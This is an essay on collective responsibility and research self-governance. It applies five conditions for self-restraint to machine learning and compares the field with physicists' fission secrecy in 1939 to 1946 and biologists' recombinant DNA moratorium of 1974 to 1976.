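# Features of the machine learning field that complicate collective responsibility

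## What a research community needs in order to govern itself

Collective responsibility falls on a group as a whole, not only on its individual members. Most discussion of it concerns nations, companies and crowds, but a scientific field is also a group, and scientists have occasionally acted as if their field owed everyone else some restraint. Nuclear physicists tried to keep fission results out of print in 1939 and 1940, and molecular biologists put off some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. Both groups were attempting self-governance, in which a research community sets and keeps rules for its own work without being legally required to. Researchers in machine learning, the field that produces today's artificial intelligence, have found this harder, largely because of how the field is made up.

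### How machine learning research works

In machine learning, a person supplies examples instead of writing out a program's rules, and a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program handles the examples well. Researchers call the adjusting "training", the numbers "weights" and the finished program a "model". Anyone who has the weights can run or change the model. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power ("compute") that only a few organisations, known as frontier labs, can afford it. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, where their peers review the papers, but many first post a preprint, a version that anyone can read online, without waiting for the review. Large companies release general-purpose models, such as the language model BERT. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer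 and colleagues, 2022) explains that smaller companies and individuals use these models as they are or fine-tune them, which means training them further for a particular purpose.

### Blame for the past, duties for the future

Responsibility can be backward-looking, meaning blame or liability for harm already done, or forward-looking, meaning a duty to prevent harm or to organise so that someone can prevent it. To blame a group, one has to show that it caused the harm in a way that deserves blame, and philosophers dispute whether a group, as distinct from its members, can deserve blame. A forward-looking duty is less exposed to that dispute. Its difficulties are more practical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005). They include whether the duty falls on those who caused the harm or on those best able to prevent the next one, and whether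 people have to create a body that could act if none exists.

Self-governance mostly concerns forward-looking responsibility, since the point of holding back an experiment is to prevent harm. But forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility affect each other. People who expect that nobody will trace a harm back to them have less reason to accept rules in advance.

When many people contribute to a result in many different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the harm it causes. Thompson (1980), a political theorist writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. Thompson argued that blaming the person at the top and blaming everyone together both distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise.

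That method has a limit, which Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, illustrates with the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. An investigator might find managers who neglected precautions, and an executive who should have known that pressure to finish quickly makes such neglect likely. Even after each has taken a fair share of the blame, the damage far exceeds the sum of their faults. Thompson therefore argues for assigning responsibility in advance. An organisation should appoint particular people to oversee its structure and change it where necessary, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. Thompson admits that this responds to the problem of many hands by adding a few more, though with clearer duties.

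Computing made the problem of many hands worse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that the problem arises in software on four levels. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, often using components from elsewhere. The product depends on other programs. It also depends on hardware, whose failures can be hard to tell apart from faults in the code.

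Nissenbaum returned to the subject in a paper with Cooper and other colleagues, which describes what machine learning has changed. One group decides what a model should learn and chooses the data. Another picks the type of model, which may come from a different company. Developers run the training many times with different settings and keep the version that does best on a measure they chose themselves. Another group monitors the model after its release. A bias could enter with the data and grow at each later step. If the builders started from someone else's pre-trained model, everyone who worked on that model also contributed to the new one.

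Cooper and colleagues call the tracing of such harms "an addressable technical challenge", and that seems right for a single system with good records. It is less clear that records would help with a whole research field, because a scientist who published a useful training method years ago may not appear anywhere in the files of the company that used it.

Responsibility can also be unclear for action that has yet to be taken. Drawing on the philosophers van de Poel and Zwart, *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes cases where something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible from cases where people need to act together to get something done. A field that needs restraint is a case of the second kind. It lacks joint action, and each researcher can truthfully say that organising it is not their job in particular.

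### Held's argument about unorganised groups

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that being unorganised doesn't always excuse people for failing to act together. Her best-known case concerns strangers in a subway car who watch one person attack another. In the version in Schmid (2016), *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, the attacker is stronger than any single passenger, but two passengers could stop the attack together, and nobody moves. No passenger had a duty to take on the attacker alone, and the passengers were not an organised group with a duty of its own. Held still thought that we would hold this random collection of people responsible for failing to act as a group.

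Held set a fairly demanding test. As Doan quotes it in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, the action required must be "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome "clearly favorable". But Held also considered people who can see that a situation calls for action but not which action. They may instead be responsible for not having made themselves into a group able to decide. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, similarly says that the blameworthy failure might be precisely that the people involved never adopted a decision procedure.

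This second failure is the one that matters for a science. Researchers disagree about nearly every concrete proposal for restraint, so it would be hard to show by Held's test that a field was to blame for rejecting a particular one. It is easier to argue that a field whose members widely expect trouble should have a way to decide what to do about it.

Doan doubts that we can generalise from Held's subway car to larger problems. In Held's kind of case, the bystanders had no part in causing the problem, one joint action solves it, and success is nearly certain. Climate change has none of these features, and Doan objects that requiring the solution to be obvious excuses everyone when no ready-made solution exists. This is an objection to the limits Held sets more than to her main idea, and if it succeeds, unorganised groups are responsible for more than she allowed.

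The philosopher Stanley Bates replied to Held in 1971 that her subway passengers were not so random, since they faced the same challenge and could talk to one another. If he is right, a research field is a better candidate for responsibility than the passengers, because its members read each other's papers, meet every year and have months to think.

It is harder to judge members who tried to make their group act. Held wrote that if the collection is responsible then every member is, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid imagines a passenger who calls the police and asks the others for help, but they all look away. That passenger belongs to the group that failed, yet seems to deserve no blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on the subject agree that open dissenters escape responsibility for what their group does, but Juha Raikka does not.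 For Raikka, opposing a harmful practice clears a person only if they can also avoid supporting the system behind it. This would not clear a researcher who signs a public warning about a technology and then goes on developing it.

### Five conditions for self-governance

Held's argument gives a scattered group a reason to organise, but says little about what it would need in order to succeed. The historical cases suggest five conditions:

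1. People know who belongs to the community.
2. Its members share norms about how to do and publish their work.
3. There is a point of control, meaning a journal, funder, material or machine that most of the work must pass through, so that whoever holds it can stop the work.
4. Researchers have a say over how others use their results.
5. Some body can decide for the community and impose sanctions on those who ignore the decision.

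This list is a working tool drawn from the historical cases, not an established theory, and others could divide it differently. The conditions can also partly substitute for one another. For instance, a strong point of control makes up for much disagreement about norms.

A research community first needs a clear membership, because its rules have to apply to someone. Petersson shows how unclear membership complicates blame. Suppose a person dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted. In a bare causal sense, every pair of people who didn't lift it is equally involved in the death, with no natural limit on which pairs count. Most of us would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly didn't. Unclear membership causes similar trouble when a field tries to set rules, because no one can tell whose agreement is needed or which members have broken the rules.

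A research community needs norms because no authority can watch every laboratory, and it needs a point of control, such as publication or funding, for when those norms fail. Holding a point of control does not by itself bring the power to punish. The physicist Leo Szilard hoped journal editors would hold back fission papers, but his scheme was voluntary and had no means of enforcement, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*. The gene-splicing rules of 1976 were easier to enforce because they applied to researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

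A research community also needs a say over how its results are used, and its members cannot get one by resigning. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project to make sure that Hitler did not get the weapon first. *Dark Material* (Rees, 2006), a lecture in Rotblat's memory, reports that he left once that danger had passed and that he was the only scientist to do so. The project continued without him. A scientist who resigns withdraws their own labour but leaves the results with whoever already has them.

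Thompson requires overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but notes that these requirements conflict because the best knowledge of an organisation often comes from friends inside it. A committee of researchers with the power to decide and punish would have the knowledge, but its independence would be doubtful because its members would be judging their colleagues and possibly their next employers. Outside bodies can also have trouble assigning blame. Thompson gives the example of the ten-member commission on the September 11 attacks, which declined to blame individuals. One of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken the commission apart.

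Even a community that met all five conditions would probably need outsiders. Aidinoff and Kaiser examined nuclear weapons, biotechnology and forensic science, and concluded that self-policing by researchers was inadequate once a powerful technology had left the laboratory.

### Rees on why a moratorium is harder today

A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research or publication. Martin Rees, an astronomer who was then president of the Royal Society, explained in a 2006 lecture why scientists would struggle to repeat the moratorium of the 1970s. The academic community had become far larger, and competition, heightened by commercial pressure, had grown more intense. Agreement also now had to be worldwide, Rees argued, because if one country alone imposed rules, its most dynamic researchers and companies would leave for a more permissive one.

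These reasons match the conditions fairly well. A larger community makes it harder to know who belongs and to maintain shared norms. Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006) reprints the appeal that began the 1974 pause. The appeal carried eleven signatures, and it is hard to think of eleven people who could speak for a much bigger field. With more competition, a group loses more by keeping a norm that a rival may break. The need for worldwide agreement weakens any point of control within one country and any body whose authority stops at a border.

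Rees offered little evidence for this beyond the remark that stem cell researchers were already moving, so it is best read as an experienced observer's judgement. One of his assumptions also does not fit machine learning well. He worried about biological and computer techniques that, unlike nuclear weapons, need no large special facilities. Training a frontier model does need such facilities, which makes them a possible point of control that Rees did not expect.

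A computer-security researcher disagreed with Rees that more restraint would be good, responding in the press and in *Censoring science* (2006), a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The researcher complained that governments had long tried to restrict what people in the field could do and publish, and cited Bishop John Wilkins, who observed in 1641 that if people had to conceal every invention open to abuse, no art or science would remain lawful. Rees had already conceded much of this. In his lecture, he dismissed as naive the idea of putting the brakes on whole areas of science, and defended restraint only for experiments that are themselves risky or unethical.

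Rees was equally impatient with fatalists, who hold that somebody somewhere will do whatever is technically possible. He said this belief is dangerous whether or not it is true, because it discourages the people who might have made a difference.

### Which conditions the features of machine learning affect

Rapid growth mainly weakens shared norms, since newcomers can arrive faster than older members can pass those norms on. To a lesser degree, it also makes it harder to know who belongs. Company control of the leading research limits researchers' say over how their work is used, because an employee who dislikes a product can argue or resign, but the company decides. The same concentration may help provide a point of control, because a few firms with enormous data centres are easier to find and bargain with than a whole discipline. When a research paper is also part of a commercial product,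 the firm has its own reasons to publish or keep quiet, which weakens both publication norms and the control that a conference or journal could have had over the work.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its original developers lose much of their control over how it is used. Membership of the community also becomes harder to define, because outsiders who modify a model become makers of it too. Norms are harder to maintain because most contributions are small, and a researcher who believes that one paper changes nothing has little reason to follow a burdensome rule. Researchers need no licence to practise, so the field has no register of members and cannot sanction them by striking them off, as a medical board can with a doctor. The work is also spread across countries, and a funder or regulator in one country can stop it only where it has authority. This complicates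 both the point of control and the choice of deciding body.

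## Nuclear physicists and the control of fission research, 1939 to 1946

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found the first evidence that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If each fission also releases enough neutrons, they can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction. Such a reaction could run a power station if controlled or destroy a city if uncontrolled. In early 1939 nobody knew whether either was possible, because nobody had measured how many neutrons each fission releases.

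Leo Szilard had been worrying about this for five years. The historian Weart's 1976 study *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard, a Hungarian refugee then living in England, patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

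### The attempt of spring 1939

When Szilard heard about fission in the United States, he wanted physicists to keep any discovery that it released neutrons from the Germans. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant taking precautions.

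Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr announced the European discovery of fission at a Washington conference on 26 January 1939, and newspapers soon carried the story. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a Columbia physicist's notebook for the next day, which records an agreement to keep the group's fission work "rigorously quiet". Because the discovery itself was already public, the group could keep secret only its work on the neutrons released by fission.

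On 2 February Szilard sent a tentative first letter to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals. He said he would send a cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

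Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the same neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, and Fermi's team confirmed the result by another method. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but said he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay publication.

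Then they learned of the French paper. Fermi concluded there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was what mattered. He also expected Joliot to give in eventually, because the Americans would see French results but the French would see no American ones. They could not agree, so they left the decision to George Pegram, head of Columbia's physics department.

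While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf sent the promised cable on 31 March, with a much better plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr doubted that the plan could work but agreed to it. The group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which was also studying neutrons from uranium, agreed too. Szilard's circle also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. According to Weart, nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so he could put anyone interested in fission neutrons in touch with Szilard's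 circle.

Joliot called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, which uranium emits some seconds after fission. Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

The French physicists later gave several reasons for publishing. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The group expected others to publish first if it waited, and feared that it would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. As far as the group knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the pact, and its members thought they might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April that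 he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question.

Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this experiment, though the French and Fermi both thought they had many rivals. The work took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. An agreement between the two groups would therefore have kept the result secret for a while. By early 1940, however, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked out, without publishing it, that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons down. Secrecy in 1939 might have gained some months, but probably not many years.

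Pegram decided that Columbia should publish. According to Szilard, the decision rested on a mistake. Rabi had found out that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and inferred that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. Szilard had a stake in the matter, but this mistake is easy to make when a secret agreement has no list of members.

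On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of these physicists warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to ministries in Berlin. The governments Szilard had worried about had official programmes or soon would.

### Why secrecy worked in 1940

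When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard hoped that the Uranium Committee, a small government body set up after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, would address this. He proposed paying young physicists who held back papers, since they had no reputation yet and were giving up more than their seniors. In April 1940, an admiral at one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

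Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, and asked Tate not to print it yet. He did this partly to put pressure on the government, which he planned to tell that the paper would appear unless it acted. He then persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. When Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard.

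In late May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper on the common form of uranium, which does not easily undergo fission. Turner predicted that inside a reactor it would turn into a new element that does. He had unknowingly described the easiest route to an atomic bomb, using the element now called plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, in a way that implied an official policy on such papers, though none existed yet. Turner agreed to delay publication.

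On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They were working on new elements and had not connected the subject with bombs, so no appeal to their consciences would have helped. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and the protest helped settle the argument about secrecy.

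Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, belonged to a division of the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. He proposed there that a committee control the publication of fission research. Smyth describes the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history that the US government released in August 1945. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a subcommittee on uranium and told the editors what it had decided. Breit promised authors that their withheld papers would eventually appear with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

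No law compelled anyone to take part, and editors were free to ignore the subcommittee. Smyth lists among its members Lyman Briggs, who directed the government's Bureau of Standards and chaired the Uranium Committee, and who served alongside academics. Weart therefore slightly overstates the case in describing the arrangement as the work of physicists alone, with no government participation.

Both this plan and the one of 1939 were voluntary, so compulsion can't explain why this one succeeded. It succeeded partly because of the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. The war had also made agreement easier to reach. In 1939 Szilard needed the consent of the physicists in Paris, but by June 1940 the Europeans had already stopped publishing, so only the Americans had to agree. Breit could also speak for a respected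 national body, while Szilard had no post.

The promise about credit was mostly kept. In March 1946 Tate had a list of 18 withheld letters and articles ready for print, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium and had been held since early 1941. Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, who were among their authors, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

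### What the silence achieved

The strongest claim for the censorship is that it kept the Germans from seeing Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi found that carbon was suitable, but the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite in January 1941 and concluded that it was not. The Germans therefore relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

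*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this seem less likely. It recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data and finds that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. The impurities in it absorbed roughly two to five times as many neutrons as those in the graphites Fermi's group tested. The Americans could make their graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke, while German imports of American coke had ended in January 1940. Fermi's figure would have told the Germans that pure carbon worked and that their problem was impurities. But a different German physicist found boron, the worst of the impurities, in the same graphite a few months after Bothe's test, and the programme still stayed with heavy water. Withholding the figure was sensible, given what Szilard knew, but it probably didn't change the outcome.

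Withholding fission papers also revealed information. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fission papers had dwindled in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed Soviet officials harder to act. Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, drew the same conclusion from foreign journals and wrote to Stalin in 1942, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He returned from the front to research in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed that a Western project existed.

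It isn't clear that a cleverer censor could have avoided a noticeable gap in the journals. Smyth reports that so many physicists went into war work that Breit's committee soon had almost no papers to review, which means the journals would have published less even without censorship. Soviet physicists inferred from the missing papers that someone was building a bomb, but could not learn from them how to build one.

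### How control passed to the state

Szilard, who had asked the government to help with secrecy, was among the first people it excluded. He recalled that in the spring of 1940 Briggs planned a meeting about uranium without him or Fermi because the subject was secret, though both eventually attended. In June Briggs told a group of scientific advisers that he would dissolve the group that day, because if the work failed and Congress investigated, it would look bad to have spent public money on the advice of people who had not been American citizens for long or at all.

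The US Army took over in June 1942 with what became known as the Manhattan Project. Breit's committee had controlled only what physicists published, but the Army also controlled who worked on the project, what each person knew and where the materials went. *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1945) introduces Szilard to the President and explains that secrecy rules prevent Szilard from telling Einstein what he is working on.

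By June 1945 some of the project's scientists in Chicago feared an arms race more than a German bomb. A committee of seven under James Franck, including Szilard and Seaborg, wrote a report dated 11 June. According to the summary in Byers (2002), *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, the committee argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, it would lose public support around the world, start an arms race and make an agreement on controlling the weapons harder to reach. The committee preferred to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place.

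The Franck report had little chance of influencing the decision to use the bomb. On 1 June a committee advising the President had recommended using it against Japan, and historians believe Truman made his decision that day. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a note suggesting that it needed little attention. Four days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Fermi, reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The government classified the Franck report as top secret. In July Szilard circulated a petition to the President, hoping that many scientists would put their moral opposition on record. The petition did not change the decision, and the United States dropped the bombs on 6 and 9 August.

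These physicists were more united and better informed than most protesters, and they had built the bomb they were protesting about, but they no longer controlled any of the decisions. They could withhold a paper in 1940, but by 1945 the government had the bomb and no longer needed their agreement.

Physicists kept some freedom over publication for a little longer. When Tate asked about his 18 papers in the spring of 1946, Richard Tolman, who had chaired the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, told him that editors had no legal duty to consult anyone, though it would be prudent. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that August, took much of this freedom away. It moved the nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian commission, as many scientists had urged. It also created a legal category, "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing their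 materials or using those materials for power, unless the government had released it. The penalties for violating these restrictions included death.

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how government control reached even scientists who had not worked on the bomb. Nine of them, at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to show that there was no secret to protect. They worked out the bomb's physics from published sources and wrote a book, one chapter of which described a method like the one used in the Nagasaki bomb. They voluntarily sent the manuscript to the War Department, which insisted that they cut the passage. The new Atomic Energy Commission then delayed the book until late 1948, when hardly anyone noticed it. One of the nine, then a graduate student, later had to answer for the book at a security hearing.

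The FBI and a congressional committee also targeted the scientists who had campaigned for civilian control, smearing the Federation of Atomic Scientists with accusations of communist sympathies. At security hearings, officials often cited national security to keep the evidence from the accused scientists' lawyers. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that the system silenced critics and did little to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from wartime spies.

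### The five conditions in physics and in machine learning

The physicists' position on the five conditions for self-governance changed a good deal in a few years.

| Condition | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 | From 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Fairly clear for the key experiment, less so for fission as a whole | Clear enough within the United States | Clear, through security clearance |
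| Shared norms | Against secrecy | In favour, because of the war | Orders and law in place of norms |
| Point of control | Tate's journal, but no hold over Paris | American journals | Uranium, factories, money and staff |
| Say over use | Little | Little | Almost none |
| Body that can decide and punish | None | Breit's committee, without sanctions | The Army, then the civilian commission |

The physicists governed themselves successfully only during the period in the middle column, and only over publication. They never had much say over how their work was used, and the conditions that grew stronger after 1942 did so under government control.

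Machine learning differs from this case in at least three ways. The first is in the physical resources required. Bohr argued in April 1939 that making a bomb would take the efforts of an entire country, and the Manhattan Project needed enormous plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. A reader of Turner's paper would still have needed uranium and a reactor. The Franck group wanted international control of the materials because ideas would spread. Training a frontier model also takes huge facilities, but once its weights are public, people can run or modify it with far less.

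The bomb also had a single customer, the US military, which could impose secrecy on everyone it paid. Companies that develop AI models sell them to the public and to other businesses, and need to tell buyers what the models can do.

Finally, the physicists were making these decisions during a war. Lawrence and Pegram accepted secrecy within about a year, and Fermi went along with it, while German armies were overrunning Europe. AI companies and governments see one another as rivals, but machine learning researchers work for many of those rivals and do not share an enemy.

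## Molecular biologists and the recombinant DNA moratorium, 1973 to 1977

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes each time it divides and may also make the proteins those genes encode. In 1974 molecular biologists asked one another to stop doing certain experiments, which went further than Szilard's request that physicists hold back their papers.

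### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, would then put the result into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, because he feared a disaster if one of the agents in use turned out to cause cancer in people. Donald Fredrickson, who later directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), tells the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

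At first Berg saw no real danger. He asked other scientists, found some of them uneasy, and that autumn put off the step involving *E. coli*. Mertz gave up the project too. She later said that society, not scientists, should decide whether such discoveries benefited it.

The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that a particular enzyme cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to join two pieces of bacterial DNA that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings. Two of the younger scientists there asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards.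 On the last morning the participants took about half an hour to vote for a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. A smaller majority voted to publish the letter.

The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. Their own letter appeared in July with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer and Cohen. It is usually called the Berg letter. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

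- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on.

They asked researchers only to think carefully before doing a third type of experiment, joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. David Baltimore, who signed the letter, later said that the case against these experiments was vaguer and that a stronger demand would have made the whole statement harder to accept. The signatories also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

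Berg (2004) reports in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium, even though many scientists resented it. Berg is not a neutral source, but Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of what the episode might teach people worried about AI, also concluded that compliance seems to have been universal. The signatories made compliance easier by asking for a short pause with a meeting at the end. The halt lasted about seven months.

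### The Asilomar meeting and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. Baltimore opened by warning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They disagreed a good deal. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions one working group had drafted, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The British biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a more promising idea, biological containment, in which researchers would use bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Several participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus.

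Lawyers spoke on the third evening. One of them, the law professor Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold researchers liable for injuries and mentioned that the Secretary of Labor might have authority over their laboratories. The organisers spent that night writing a statement. The next morning, Brenner had the participants vote on its central point, that work should go on with safeguards and "the pause is over", and nearly all agreed. The full statement passed shortly after noon, with four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voting against it. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe the meeting as extending the moratorium, but according to Fredrickson it replaced the moratorium with rules that still prohibited a few experiments.

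An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the meeting closed. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines gave each type of experiment a biological containment level and a physical one, which ranged from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

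The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. This record limits what anyone can learn from the case because, as Grace points out, the precautions were never tested against a serious danger. Grace also notes that the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

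### Why researchers complied

Molecular biology was a small field, and the people asking for restraint were among its leaders. Several had won Nobel Prizes or soon would. A young researcher who ignored the letter would have defied the people who reviewed papers and grant applications. The signatories could also say exactly which experiments they meant. Few scientists had to give up their whole research programme, and anyone could tell whether a proposed experiment fell under the ban.

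Funding mattered more once there were guidelines to enforce. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90 per cent of research funding at the time, and some private funders adopted its rules too. A university biologist who wanted a grant therefore had little choice but to follow them. But funding cannot explain why people observed the moratorium, because no funder was enforcing it. Informal pressure seems to have been enough for seven months, but it probably would not have been enough for years.

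Fear of outside intervention also pushed participants to act. Many believed that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and Dworkin's talk added the prospect of lawsuits. Berg recalled that after the lawyers' session nobody felt able to go home without recommending something. Pollack, Berg and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to consider other people's experiments dangerous and their own safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

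Grace's most surprising finding is that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most academic organisations did, even though the guidelines did not bind them and critics expected them to take advantage of this. Their laboratories and plants stood in towns whose residents might have picketed them, and they could afford secure facilities that universities could not. The evidence is mainly what Berg and Baltimore remembered forty years later, so the comparison is an impression, not a measurement. Companies also had little to give up in 1974 because, according to Berg, most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technique for the first five or ten years.

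### The patent and the insulin race

Some scientists put public safety ahead of their own interests, as they are usually credited with doing, but a commercial race was starting at the same time. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs that race from letters and university files. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared. In November, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of copying genes in bacteria, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors.

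John Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer, refused to sign away their claims to be co-inventors. Morrow also asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had largely paid for. Berg knew about the patent application before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Helling raised it with Cohen at the meeting, but Cohen would not talk about it. Most participants probably did not know about it. Cohen said that he would not profit personally, and later argued that Stanford could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. Stanford's licensing manager had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' responsible conduct, not the patent.

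The moratorium covered experiments, not property, so the patent application did not break it. But the application meant that two of the eleven people asking others to wait stood to be named as inventors of the field's basic method, and possibly as its owners. In April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make medicines with the technique.

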